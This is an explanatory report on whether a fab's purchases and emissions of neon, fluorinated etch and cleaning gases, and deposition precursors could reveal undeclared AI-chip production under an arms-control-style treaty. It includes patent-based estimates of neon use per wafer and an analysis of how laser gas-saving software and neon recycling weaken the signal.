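# Neon, Fluorinated Gases and Deposition Precursors as Indicators of Chip Fabrication

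## What gases a chip fab uses and why anyone would track them

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, polished discs that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. It lays thin films on each wafer and cuts patterns into them hundreds of times, mostly with gases. The fab needs fresh gas for as long as it runs. The machines use up part of the gas, and some of the rest escapes through the exhaust into the air.

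Suppose a state has signed an agreement to report its production of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. It declares three fabs. The other parties want to know whether it also runs a fourth, or an unreported production line inside one of the three. Either one counts here as an undeclared fab. Inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about, so they first need evidence from outside it. The gas that a fab buys and releases might provide that evidence, and might also show how much the fab makes.

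The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend watching the chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The notes do not mention gases, but a state that already owns its lithography machines, or has learned to build them, is past those chokepoints and still needs materials, including gases, every month. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists fabs' purchases and their suppliers' sales among the things a verification system could monitor.

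Baker also notes that centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect some distance away, and sees no obvious analogue for AI. The fluorinated gases in a fab's exhaust are probably the closest equivalent for chipmaking.

### One wafer, step by step

In a typical cycle, a wafer first goes into a deposition chamber, where a reactive gas called a deposition precursor flows over it, breaks down or reacts at the surface, and leaves a solid film. Silane, a molecule of silicon and hydrogen, leaves silicon, or silicon dioxide if the chamber also holds a source of oxygen. Tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) leaves tungsten metal for electrical contacts. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) reports that demand from AI servers and advanced memory is tightening the world's supply of WF6.

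The next step is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres from an excimer laser, a pulsed laser in which krypton or argon briefly joins with fluorine to form a molecule that emits ultraviolet light. The gas in the laser is mostly neon and needs regular refills. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which ASML's *Light and lasers* describes as more than 14 times shorter. A carbon dioxide laser produces this light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma, as TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* explains, so an EUV source needs no neon laser mixture. It does need a lot of hydrogen to clean off stray tin.

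Making advanced chips still requires neon. Chipmakers use EUV for what ASML's *EUV lithography systems* calls the "highly complex foundation layers" of chips at the 7, 5 and 3 nanometre nodes (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer). Accounts differ on how many layers that is. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, TSMC's 3 nanometre node uses EUV on only a handful of critical layers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* quotes a higher count from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, of over ten layers at 5 nanometres and over 20 at 3. On either count, most of the patterning still runs on DUV machines. Memory relies on DUV even more, and Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes it as dominant for the core layers of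 HBM.

A fab can also do without EUV. SemiWiki recounts that Chinese manufacturers reached a 7 nanometre-class node with DUV alone by using multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures to get features finer than one exposure allows. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7 nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine with EUV. An undeclared fab in a country cut off from EUV machines would therefore expose and etch each wafer many more times than a TSMC fab does.

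Etching turns the printed pattern into a physical one. The tool breaks a gas into plasma, a partly ionised cloud, and an electric field drives the ions straight down into the parts of the film that the coating leaves bare. The usual insulator between a chip's wires is silicon dioxide, a glass that is very hard to remove. Fluorine removes it by forming compounds with silicon that evaporate, while carbon in the same gas combines with the oxygen. Fabs therefore use fluorocarbons such as CF4, CHF3 and c-C4F8, for which the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Fluorochemicals Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) reports no known substitute. The consortium, a group of chipmakers and suppliers, was arguing against restrictions on these chemicals, so it had a motive to stress that they are indispensable, though the chemistry supports the claim. The paper also notes that multiple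 patterning multiplied the number of etch steps for a given structure by two, four or more, and that gas use rose with it.

The last step is cleaning the deposition chamber. Deposition coats the chamber walls as well as the wafer, and if the coating on the walls flakes, the particles ruin the chips. So the fab regularly strips the coating off with fluorine atoms, which it gets by breaking up nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) in a plasma. Fabs previously used C2F6 and CF4 but switched to NF3 because more of it reacts in the chamber and less escapes.

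The wafer then repeats the cycle. At some points, gases such as diborane, phosphine and arsine also add boron, phosphorus or arsenic to the wafer, which changes how the silicon conducts. The number of steps has grown with each generation, and the consortium cites a projection of a roughly 2.5-fold rise between the 28 and 3 nanometre nodes. Most of the resulting growth in emissions comes from extra deposition, because each additional film requires more chamber cleaning, which uses more NF3.

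### Bulk gases and specialty gases

Fabs pipe bulk gases, chiefly nitrogen, oxygen, argon and hydrogen, through the building. *Invisible materials*, by Pilgrim and Stockman of the major gas supplier Linde, compares the nitrogen a large flash-memory fab takes in each day to the weight of 500 elephants, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes. That is too much to deliver practically by truck, so almost all fabs working with 300 millimetre wafers make their nitrogen on site, in an air separation unit that chills air until it liquefies and then distils it into its components. Carl Jackson, a gas-industry veteran interviewed in ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*, says these units are 30 to 40 metres tall, can cost $50 to 60 million or more, and commit the supplier and fab to each other for 15 to 20 years. Hydrogen has usually come by truck, but EUV machines use enough of it that leading fabs now have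 reason to produce it on site too. Helium, another bulk gas, always comes from elsewhere, since producers extract it from a small number of natural gas deposits.

Specialty gases are the reactive gases used for deposition, etching and cleaning. Jackson counts 60 or 70 of them in a typical fab, and the trade body SEMI covers 71 in its 2026 market report, according to the Compressed Gas Association's *The Gases Behind the Chips*. Chemical plants make them, often in another country, and ship them in cylinders, commonly under rolling one-year contracts. Large fabs now use so much NF3, silane, ammonia, hydrogen chloride and nitrous oxide that they take these gases in ISO containers, which are vessels built to the standard dimensions of freight containers.

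| Gas | Step in the fab | Other major users | Do advanced chips need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Purging tools, pumps and pipes throughout | Chemicals, metals, food packing | Yes, like all chips |
| Hydrogen | Growing silicon layers; cleaning EUV light sources | Oil refining, fertiliser | Yes, and more of it where EUV machines run |
| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | Medical scanners | Yes, like all chips |
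| Neon laser mixtures | DUV lithography | Lasers for display-making and eye surgery | Yes, for every layer that EUV does not print |
| CF4, CHF3, c-C4F8 | Etching | Display panels, some refrigeration | Yes, and more where multiple patterning is heavy |
| SF6 | Etching | Electrical switchgear | Yes, but older lines use it too |
| NF3 | Cleaning deposition chambers | Display panels, solar cells | Yes, and more per wafer as films multiply |
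| Silane | Depositing silicon and its compounds | Display panels, solar cells | Yes, like all chips |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Depositing tungsten | Few outside chips | Yes, in logic and memory alike |
| Arsine, phosphine, diborane | Doping | LEDs, solar cells | Yes, like all chips |

The right-hand column contains no gas that only advanced chips need. In Jackson's words, "This is every chip everywhere that needs this chemistry set."

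### Five places to observe a gas

Someone could measure a gas at five points: production, sale or shipment, storage at the fab, use in a tool, and release into the air.

Gas production is visible mainly to the gas company and any ministry that collects its figures. An observer can learn little about any one fab from specialty gas production, because a single plant supplies many customers. A nitrogen plant, however, usually stands beside the fab. Anyone with satellite images can look for its distillation column, the tallest and most prominent structure in the gas yard. But Pilgrim and Stockman note that the yard can be several kilometres from the fab, and that one large plant in a science park may supply several fabs by pipeline.

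Sales and shipments leave records with the supplier, the carrier and, where the gas crosses a border, the customs office, some of which outsiders can use. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, used an analysis of customs data to show how supply routes shifted after disruptions in Qatar and a temporary Chinese export ban. Such data show which country a gas went to but rarely which factory, and they omit domestic sales. A government can track sales within its own market in much more detail. A US law of 2020, for instance, set up electronic tracking of hydrofluorocarbons, a family that includes CHF3, as they move through commerce. Purity can also help identify buyers. Industry uses hundreds of thousands of tonnes of hydrofluoric acid at 99.9 percent purity, but Jackson says that chipmakers need at least 99.9999 percent, so an order for the purer grade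 greatly narrows the list of possible buyers.

The fab's operator can see the stock, as can the supplier who replaces the empties. Fire and safety authorities know at least what the fab has permission to hold. Tanks and containers in the yard are visible from above, but cylinders are kept indoors in ventilated cabinets, which normally have leak sensors, according to MKS's *Semiconductor Gas Storage and Delivery*. Most importantly, fabs keep barely any safety stock of specialty gases, and they can order and store only about a month's supply of hydrofluoric acid. Deliveries to a normally run fab therefore follow its consumption closely.

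Gas use in the tool would be the best measurement because it ties gas directly to wafers, but it is also the one the fewest people can make. The operator knows the flow of every gas into every chamber, and the toolmaker knows the recipe it originally supplied, but manufacturers guard those recipes. An inspector would need meters inside the fab, and an undeclared fab would have no inspectors.

The exhaust is the only point where someone without access to the fab or its suppliers could in principle detect the gas itself. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Semiconductor Industry*, 10 to 80 percent of the fluorinated greenhouse gas entering a tool passes through unreacted. Fabs can destroy much of this gas before it reaches the air, a treatment called abatement. The gas that escapes is long-lived, and the PFAS consortium gives atmospheric lifetimes of 10,000 years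 for C2F6 and 50,000 years for CF4. Silane, by contrast, turns to silica on contact with air, and a fab's nitrogen can't be distinguished from the nitrogen that makes up most of the atmosphere. Where the law requires it, fabs also report their own emissions to the environmental regulator, as individual American fabs do to EPA.

### Four tests of an indicator

An indicator is any flow, price or emission that someone uses as a sign of fab activity. It is more useful if it rises with output, distinguishes advanced chips from other products, appears quickly, and is hard for a state to hide.

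A gas is a good indicator of a fab's output if its use rises with wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production, usually counted by the month. Nitrogen may be a poor indicator because vacuum pumps need a constant flow of it even when the tools are idle, so a half-empty fab may use nearly as much as a full one. Use of gases that touch the wafer should follow output more closely, though the amount of gas used per wafer varies with the tool, the recipe and the product.

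Telling advanced chips from the rest is harder, as the last column of the table shows. The quantity of gas used per wafer might help, because newer chips take more steps, but total gas use alone can't distinguish a small advanced line from a larger, older one. If gas use simply followed the step count, a line starting 20,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres would consume as much as one starting 50,000 at 28 nanometres. Display and solar factories also use several of these gases, which makes the source of demand harder to identify.

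Some observation points provide information much sooner than others. The gas yard is built alongside the main building and has to work before the first tool is moved in, so observers can detect a fab well before it makes any chips. Emission reports arrive much later. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026, so gas released in January 2025 could go unreported for almost 22 months. The same document cites a September 2025 proposal to permanently end reporting obligations for 46 categories of emitter.

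The economics favour a state that wants to hide a fab. Jackson estimates that all the gases together make up around 10 percent of the cost of making a chip, so a government could pay double for every gas, buying through front companies and roundabout routes, and raise the cost of its chips by only about a tenth. It could also treat the exhaust with better abatement, which is ordinary good practice and would not raise suspicion, or build the new line next to a declared fab and share its gas supply. But a fab missing even one of the sixty gases cannot run, and the government could not stockpile them all because some react with their cylinders and soon spoil.

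## How much neon lithography lasers use

Unlike most of the gases a fab buys, neon has few other large users. Cacouris and Rausa, in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, cite press reports that chipmakers use more than 70 percent of the world's neon as laser gas. Both work for Cymer, an ASML company with more lithography lasers in service than any other maker. A country's neon purchases should therefore track its chipmaking more closely than its purchases of NF3 do, since display and solar factories also buy NF3. To estimate wafer output from neon purchases, an observer has to know how much neon each wafer takes, but laser makers tend to advertise percentage savings rather than litres used. The figures in litres have to come from their patents, which describe the gas routine in detail, and from market estimates.

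### How a laser wears out its gas

An excimer laser is a metal chamber of gas at about three atmospheres, with two long electrodes inside. *Automatic fluorine control system*, a 1998 Cymer patent by Carlesi, Rokni and colleagues, describes a laser whose electrodes are about 70 centimetres long and 1.6 centimetres apart. Its power supply puts about 20,000 volts across the gap 1,000 times a second. Newer models fire 6,000 times a second, according to Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, also of Cymer.

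Each discharge strips electrons from some atoms and excites others. Krypton and argon normally don't bond with other elements, but in this state either one can join with fluorine to form krypton fluoride (KrF) or argon fluoride (ArF). The molecule exists only while it holds the extra energy. Within nanoseconds it releases that energy as ultraviolet light and falls apart. A machine called a scanner exposes each spot on the wafer with many pulses of this light as the wafer moves under the projected pattern.

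Neon is the buffer gas. When krypton and fluorine collide to form the light-emitting molecule, they generally need a third particle to carry off some of the energy, or they separate again. That particle is usually a neon atom, because almost every atom in the chamber is neon. Neon does not become part of the molecule or react with fluorine. Cacouris and Rausa report that helium, the obvious substitute, makes the laser much less efficient.

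| Gas | KrF laser (248 nm) | ArF laser (193 nm) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | About 99% | 96–97% | Carries off energy so the molecule can form |
| Krypton | About 1% | None | Forms KrF |
| Argon | None | 3–4% | Forms ArF |
| Fluorine | 0.1% | 0.1% | Joins with the krypton or argon |

These figures come from Carlesi and colleagues, and other recipes differ by a percentage point or two. The ArF blend in *System for reclaiming, rebalancing and recirculating laser gas mixtures* (Vininski and Scott, 2018) also contains about ten parts per million of xenon, which improves the laser's performance.

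Firing the laser degrades its gas mixture. Fluorine reacts with the metal inside the chamber and forms a dust of solid compounds, while carbon compounds and traces of air build up in the gas (Dunstan, O'Brien and colleagues, 2008, *Laser gas injection system*). The controller can compensate for a while by raising the voltage, but the laser must take in fresh gas before the voltage reaches its upper limit.

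The laser usually refreshes its gas through an inject, in which it lets in a little fresh gas while still firing, then bleeds the chamber back to its original pressure. It also has to stop occasionally for a full refill. Cymer's *System and method for high accuracy gas refill* describes how a refill works. The laser pumps its chambers down to about a fifth of an atmosphere and adds a fluorine-free blend from one bottle. A fan mixes the gas. The laser then adds a fluorine-bearing blend from another bottle until the pressure is slightly too high, and bleeds off the excess.

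Neither operation destroys neon, but the gas leaves the laser contaminated. Fabs normally vent it after a scrubber removes the fluorine, though chipmakers such as SK hynix have developed ways to recover the neon, according to Semiconductor Digest.

Refills used to account for much more of the total. Carlesi and colleagues recommended one every five to ten days. Dunstan and colleagues wrote that by 2008 ArF lasers needed one as often as every 100 million pulses, or daily on the busiest scanners, and that each refill stopped lithography for about 18 minutes. Cymer then extended the interval to one billion pulses and later to two billion. Cacouris and Rausa now describe refills as a very small part of gas use, so almost all the neon enters through injects.

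### Litres per laser

The patents give enough figures to calculate a laser's yearly consumption, with all volumes measured at atmospheric pressure. The first step is to find how much gas the chamber holds. In Carlesi and colleagues' example, a laser takes in 640 cubic centimetres of a 1 percent fluorine blend over two hours to restore its fluorine concentration from 0.087 to 0.10 percent. The blend contains 6.4 cubic centimetres of pure fluorine, which is 0.013 percent of the gas in the chamber, so the chamber holds about 49 litres.

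In an example inject routine from Dunstan and colleagues, the laser adds 7.9 kilopascals of fresh gas to a chamber at about 300 kilopascals once per million pulses. This replaces 2.6 percent of the gas, or 1.3 litres. Modern lasers have two chambers, one to make a beam of very pure colour and one to amplify it, so the whole laser uses 2.6 litres per million pulses. Refilling both chambers every billion pulses would add only 4 percent to this, which fits Cacouris and Rausa's description.

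Dunstan and colleagues put the time lost to refills at 7.5 minutes a day. At 18 minutes per refill, that is one refill every 2.4 days. With one refill per 100 million pulses, the laser fires about 42 million times a day and would use about 39,000 litres a year. A laser on one of the busiest scanners, firing 100 million times a day, would use about 94,000 litres a year.

These results assume the chamber size of an older, single-chamber laser and a gas injection that the patent gives as an example, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Vininski and Scott describe a similar routine, with a partial gas exchange about every two and a half minutes when the laser is running at full rate. At 6,000 pulses a second, that is one exchange per 900,000 pulses, alternating between chambers, compared with one per 500,000 in Cymer's example.

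Cymer's savings provide a better check. Cacouris and Rausa expected its gas-saving measures to save over 70 million litres a year across about 2,500 lasers, or about 28,000 litres per laser. If the measures halved consumption, each laser's use would have fallen from 56,000 litres a year to 28,000. But the average cut may well have been smaller. Fukuda, of the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton, gives savings of up to 50 percent for the company's newest ArF lasers and only 25 percent for its KrF and older ArF models. With an average cut of 30 percent, use per Cymer laser would have fallen from 93,000 litres a year to 65,000.

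### From litres to wafers

Dunstan and colleagues assume that exposing one layer of a memory wafer takes about a minute, and that a wafer has 25 such layers. At that rate, a scanner that ran for 95 percent of the year would make 500,000 exposures.

| Basis | Litres per laser per year | Litres per exposure | Litres per wafer of 25 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent routine, 42 million pulses a day | 39,000 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
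| Patent routine, 100 million pulses a day | 94,000 | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| Cymer's lasers before the 2015 savings | 56,000–93,000 | 0.11–0.19 | 2.8–4.7 |
| Cymer's lasers after the 2015 savings | 28,000–65,000 | 0.06–0.13 | 1.4–3.3 |

Faster scanners make more exposures than this, but they also fire more pulses, so neon use per exposure should change less than neon use per laser.

The other way to estimate neon use per wafer is to divide the industry's total neon by its total silicon. The market research firm Techcet estimated that chip production used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. A cubic metre of neon weighs about 0.9 kilograms, so 540 tonnes is 600,000 cubic metres, or 600 million litres. Wafer makers shipped roughly 14 billion square inches of silicon that year, equivalent to about 128 million 300-millimetre wafers. That averages 4.7 litres,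 or about four grams, per wafer.

Unit errors are easy to make here. *Understanding the science behind the neon shortage*, in Advanced Science News, gives world production as 540,000 metric tons, which would mean thousands of litres per wafer. Fukuda's figure for world output in 2015, 400 million litres, is only 360 tonnes. The conversion used here also fits the Reuters report, in which two Ukrainian companies that together produced roughly 255,000 to 360,000 cubic metres a year for chipmaking held about half the market. This match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the estimate, because Reuters also calculated the share from Techcet's figures.

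The industry average of 4.7 litres matches the top of the table's range, but it is 1.4 to 3.4 times higher than the last row, which is the right comparison because Cymer's gas-saving software had been available for years by 2021. The true gap is probably wider, because many wafers get fewer than 25 excimer exposures. According to TrendForce, excimer lasers are used only for circuit features smaller than about 220 nanometres, and older production lines use lamps that need no neon. It would also take between 9,000 and 21,000 lasers, using 28,000 to 65,000 litres each, to consume 600 million litres, and Cymer, with the largest fleet, had 2,500 in 2015.

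Lasers probably fired more pulses a day in 2021 than in 2015. This would help explain the total, but not the gap per wafer, because the extra pulses mostly print extra layers. Some fabs may have returned to settings that use more gas once the shortage eased. Some neon also never reaches a laser, because suppliers lose gas in purification and blending, cylinders go back partly full, and some companies stockpiled neon after 2014 (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022, *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*). Techcet may count all of this as consumption. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes, so the safest working range is 0.05 to 0.2 litres per exposure.

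Techcet's figure of 540 tonnes is for the last year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and later sources tend not to measure neon by weight. TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) forecasts 5.5 percent growth for the year, but in the dollar value of all electronic gases combined. In 2023, SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* projected that demand for specialty gases would rise by 30 percent over four years. If neon demand rose by the same percentage from 540 tonnes, it would reach about 700 tonnes in 2027, before any allowance for recycling.

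### Pulses that make no chips

Neon use rises with the number of times the laser fires, and a laser fires for many reasons besides making chips to sell. Fabs expose test wafers to check focus and alignment, and they strip and re-expose wafers that came out badly. Cymer notes that after a refill, the laser may fire test pulses while its controller adds and releases gas until the beam is right. Research lines use as much neon per pulse as production lines.

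A laser uses gas even when it isn't firing. In Carlesi and colleagues' patent, a laser takes in about 500 cubic centimetres an hour when firing continuously, 120 on standby with its fan running, and 10 with the fan off. Over a year, that comes to about 4,400 litres for continuous firing and 1,050 for standby with the fan running. Fabs usually schedule refills by the calendar, regardless of use, so refills every five to ten days would add another 1,800 to 3,600 litres in either case. A laser on standby all year with its fan running would then use about half as much neon as one firing continuously.

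Newer lasers refill far less often, and many can time their injects by counting pulses, so the share of neon used by idle lasers is probably smaller today. It is not zero, because Dunstan and colleagues also allow for injects timed by the clock. Neon use may therefore make a half-empty fab look busier than it is.

Output can also rise without a matching rise in neon use. Rokitski and colleagues describe a laser that raises power from 90 to 120 watts by using stronger pulses at the same rate. Each spot on the wafer needs a fixed amount of light, so each exposure takes fewer of the stronger pulses. Gas use also depends on the laser's age, because some chambers contaminate their gas more slowly as they get older, though their worn electrodes consume more fluorine.

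Access to a laser's own records removes most of this uncertainty. Gigaphoton (2014) introduced an upgrade that displays a laser's gas consumption in real time, and a controller that schedules gas by pulse count has to keep that count. Inspectors inside a declared fab could add up the gas use logged by the declared lasers and compare it with the neon delivered to the site. A large surplus of delivered neon would suggest undeclared lasers. This check would work best for detecting a hidden production line in a known fab, provided that the logs had not been falsified and the inspectors could account for stock and recovered gas. Inspectors would have no logs from a fab they had not located, so the factor-of-four uncertainty would remain there.

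### Multiple patterning and EUV

Each extra DUV exposure in multiple patterning uses more neon. The Tom's Hardware counts of up to 34 steps with DUV alone and nine with EUV almost certainly cover only the finest layers, because nobody could print a whole 7 nanometre chip in nine exposures. To show the scale, suppose that both versions of the chip also have 40 easier layers that take one DUV exposure each.

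| | DUV only | EUV for the finest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the finest layers | 34 DUV | 9 EUV |
| Exposures for the other layers (assumed) | 40 DUV | 40 DUV |
| DUV exposures in total | 74 | 40 |
| Neon per wafer, at 0.05–0.2 litres per exposure | 3.7–14.8 litres | 2–8 litres |

The DUV-only process uses nearly twice as much neon as the other. With 30 easier layers the ratio would be 2.1, and with 60 it would be 1.6. Either way, the difference between the processes is smaller than the uncertainty about how much neon one exposure uses, so a fab using 6 litres per wafer could be running either process. An observer who knew how much neon that fab's lasers used per exposure could better tell which process it was running.

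The calculation also treats every patterning step as an exposure, which exaggerates the effect. In self-aligned patterning, the fab exposes a layer once, coats the sides of the resulting lines with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving the film to form twice as many. Because the extra lines come from deposition and etching, a chipmaker that relies on this method needs less additional neon than one would estimate from the number of steps, and more precursor and etching gas.

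Still, a state cut off from EUV machines would need more neon per advanced chip than TSMC does, which helps anyone looking for an undeclared fab there. But the quantities are small. One to three of the 6,000-litre bottles Fukuda mentions would supply a thousand DUV-only wafers. Neon is also cheap. DeCarlo and Goodman put the average value of Ukraine's rare-gas exports in 2021 at $228 per cubic metre. At that price even 15 litres cost less than four dollars, so a premium for buying through intermediaries would hardly matter.

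### Krypton, argon and fluorine

Tracking the quantities of the other gases in the mixture adds little. Fabs already pipe in argon in bulk for other purposes, and Vininski and Scott consider it too plentiful to be worth recovering from a laser. Carlesi and colleagues' laser consumed about 10 milligrams of fluorine in two hours. At that rate, it would use about 44 grams in a year.

Krypton is scarcer than neon. *Gas replenishment method and apparatus for excimer lasers* describes how each bleed removes some krypton from the chamber, which the fresh gas has to replace. But at 1 percent of the mixture, krypton would account for only 400 litres in a KrF laser that used 40,000 litres of gas in a year.

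The type of blend is more informative than any of these amounts. Suppliers mix the gases before delivery, and ArF and KrF lasers use different blends. Chipmakers use the shorter ArF wavelength for finer layers, and multiple patterning mainly adds ArF exposures. A customer whose orders shift towards ArF blends is therefore probably printing finer features or printing each layer more times. This would help to distinguish an advanced fab from one making simple chips on old equipment, but not a 7 nanometre line from a 28 nanometre one, since both depend heavily on ArF lasers.

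### What an EUV source uses instead

An EUV source uses tin, a carbon dioxide laser and hydrogen instead of neon. The hydrogen combines with stray tin on the mirrors to form a gas that pumps can remove. According to Hege's *Gas applications in lithography*, hydrogen also absorbs little EUV light, so it can fill the space the beam passes through.

Edwards, a maker of vacuum equipment, estimates that each EUV tool uses around 600 litres of hydrogen a minute and expects this to rise. A tool running all year would need about 315 million litres, thousands of times the volume of neon that a DUV laser uses. That is only about 28 tonnes, very little compared with what oil refineries and fertiliser plants use. Delivery records would not include hydrogen that a fab makes itself or recovers from the exhaust, for which Edwards sells a system.

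Carbon dioxide is a worse indicator. Hege notes that most of it is produced for the food and drink industry, and that fabs can buy food-grade gas and purify it themselves. The most advanced DUV machines use it too, to prevent bubbles in the film of water between the lens and the wafer, so a purchase would not show that the buyer had EUV. Tin is an ordinary industrial metal that electronics factories buy for solder.

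All of these are harder to connect to a fab than neon is. Hydrogen might still help, since an on-site hydrogen plant or a row of storage tanks is visible from above, but an observer would need another reason to suspect the building. For a fab with EUV, ASML's machines are a far better thing to look for.

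## How recycling and gas-saving weaken the neon signal

A fab's neon purchases follow its output only if its lasers use a steady amount of gas per exposure and the fab vents the used gas. Laser makers have written control software that injects less gas per exposure. Recovery systems clean the used gas and return it to the lasers, so the fab buys less neon even though the lasers use as much as before. In April 2024 chipmakers were still releasing their used neon into the air, according to KED Global, a Korean business news site.

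### Software that injects less

When neon ran short in 2015, Cymer cut its lasers' consumption by about 30 percent within several weeks, using stopgap settings that made the lasers less efficient. It then rewrote the software that controls when gas is added. Cacouris and Rausa explain that such a change normally takes six to nine months of testing on a few lasers. Cymer instead tested it on more than 40 lasers in a dozen fabs, confirmed a 50 percent saving with stable performance, and released it to all chipmakers that September. Most of the saving must have come from smaller or less frequent injections, since refills already used very little gas.

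Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015) reports that Cymer expected the next version of its software to cut neon use by up to 75 percent on ArF lasers. A full 75 percent cut would lower the pre-2015 estimate from 0.11–0.19 litres per exposure to 0.03–0.05 litres. The working range of 0.05–0.2 litres may therefore start too high for a fab that runs the newest software.

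New gas-saving software may not leave a purchase record either. Gigaphoton offered its software free for a limited period, according to Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton launches "Neon Gas Rescue Program" to address shortage* (2015). Someone tracking a fab's neon that autumn could have seen purchases halve while output stayed the same. But each update lowers consumption only once, and the drop would appear in the laser's gas records.

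### Inside a recovery system

*Laser gas regenerating apparatus and electronic device manufacturing method* (Tsushima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020), a Gigaphoton patent application, describes a system that sits in the fab and connects directly to the lasers. Spent gas first passes through a trap containing calcium oxide and zeolite, a porous mineral. The fluorine reacts with the calcium oxide, leaving calcium fluoride in the trap and releasing oxygen, which flows on with the neon. A filter then catches dust, and the gas collects in a tank until there is enough for a pump to compress.

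The compressed gas flows over a heated nickel or copper catalyst that removes the oxygen, then through a zirconium alloy that absorbs traces of water, nitrogen and carbon oxides. In Vininski and Scott's similar design, the purifiers reduce impurities from a few hundred parts per million to less than one. The remaining gas is mostly neon, still mixed with the argon or krypton.

Xenon levels are harder to control. ArF lasers need only a trace of xenon, but some of it reacts with fluorine in the chamber, so the concentration falls each time the gas is recycled. Suzuki, Yashiro and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Laser gas purifying system*, note that even a small drop can affect the laser, and that the instrument for measuring such traces is large and expensive. Their system removes the xenon and adds back a known dose. Tsushima and colleagues instead estimate the loss from how much fluorine-bearing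 gas the lasers have received, and add xenon in proportion. The corrected mixture then passes through another tank and filter before returning to the lasers.

Recycling does not recover the fluorine, which the lasers get from a separate cylinder. In the example in Vininski and Scott's patent, this cylinder holds 1 percent fluorine, 3.5 percent argon and the rest neon. Gas in the laser chamber is about 0.1 percent fluorine, so at least a tenth of the gas the laser takes in must come from the cylinder, plus a little more to replace the fluorine that the discharges consume. The cylinder's gas is nearly all newly bought neon, so with this blend, recycled gas can supply at most just under 90 percent of a laser's neon. The patent also covers mixing fluorine into the recycled gas on site, which could raise this limit.

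A fab can also have its supplier clean the spent gas. Cacouris and Rausa mention several factories that planned to bottle theirs and send it back for reprocessing.

### What companies have recovered

The highest recovery rates come from laser makers' own trials. Gigaphoton (2016) announced field tests of its hTGM recycler, which serves up to five lasers. With five KrF lasers connected, it recycled 85 percent of the gas while laser performance stayed stable. An in-house test on one ArF laser reached 92 percent, slightly above the limit calculated here, so the test may have used a richer fluorine blend or counted recovery differently.

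Cymer worked with a gas supplier on a neon recycling system for several ArF lasers in one fab. Roman, Kanawade and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in DUV light source sustainability*, give its output as "<90%" of the neon those lasers need. The "<" could be a misprint for ">", but "less than" is plausible because the lasers still need fresh fluorine blend. Commercial systems followed. EFC Gases & Advanced Materials announced one that Cymer had approved for use with its lasers in *EFC Launches Cymer-Qualified Neon Gas Recycling System* (2023).

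Chipmakers give lower figures. SK hynix (2024) reported a recovery rate of 72.7 percent for a process it developed with TEMC, a Korean gas company, and planned to reach 77 percent by improving purification. It calculates the rate by multiplying the figures for emission, capture and purification, so losses at each stage compound. For instance, if 95 percent of the neon left the lasers as exhaust, the fab captured 85 percent of that, and purification kept 90 percent of the captured neon, the recovery rate would be 72.7 percent.

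Samsung planned to meet 75 percent of its lithography neon needs with recycled gas from 2025, according to KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing*. It is unclear whether it did. SK hynix's goal for 2025 was to bring ten recycled materials, including neon, to material evaluation, the third of its five development stages, which is well short of recycling in every fab. Recovery rates therefore probably vary widely between fabs, from zero to perhaps 90 percent.

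High prices made these projects attractive. SK hynix expected recycling to save 40 billion won (about $30 million) a year at one fab in its planned Yongin complex, based on the price of neon in 2022, when supplies were short. According to KED Global, all of South Korea's neon imports in 2023 cost $16.8 million. At ordinary prices, recycling saves far less money, and fabs do it mainly to secure their supply. A state that expected other countries to cut off its neon would have that reason to recycle whatever the price.

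### What purchases show when the recovery rate is unknown

Suppose a fab's lasers use *U* litres of neon a year and recycled gas supplies a fraction *r* of it. The fab then buys

*P* = (1 − *r*) × *U*

An observer who knows *P* and wants *U* has to divide by (1 − *r*), which becomes very small as recovery improves.

To see the effect on estimates of output, take a fab that buys 1 million litres a year and makes the DUV-only 7 nanometre chip from the earlier example, which needs 74 exposures per wafer. At 0.1 litres per exposure, each wafer uses 7.4 litres.

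| Share of neon recovered | Litres bought per 100 litres used | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 23,000 |
| 72.7% | 27 | 41,000 |
| 85% | 15 | 75,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 113,000 |

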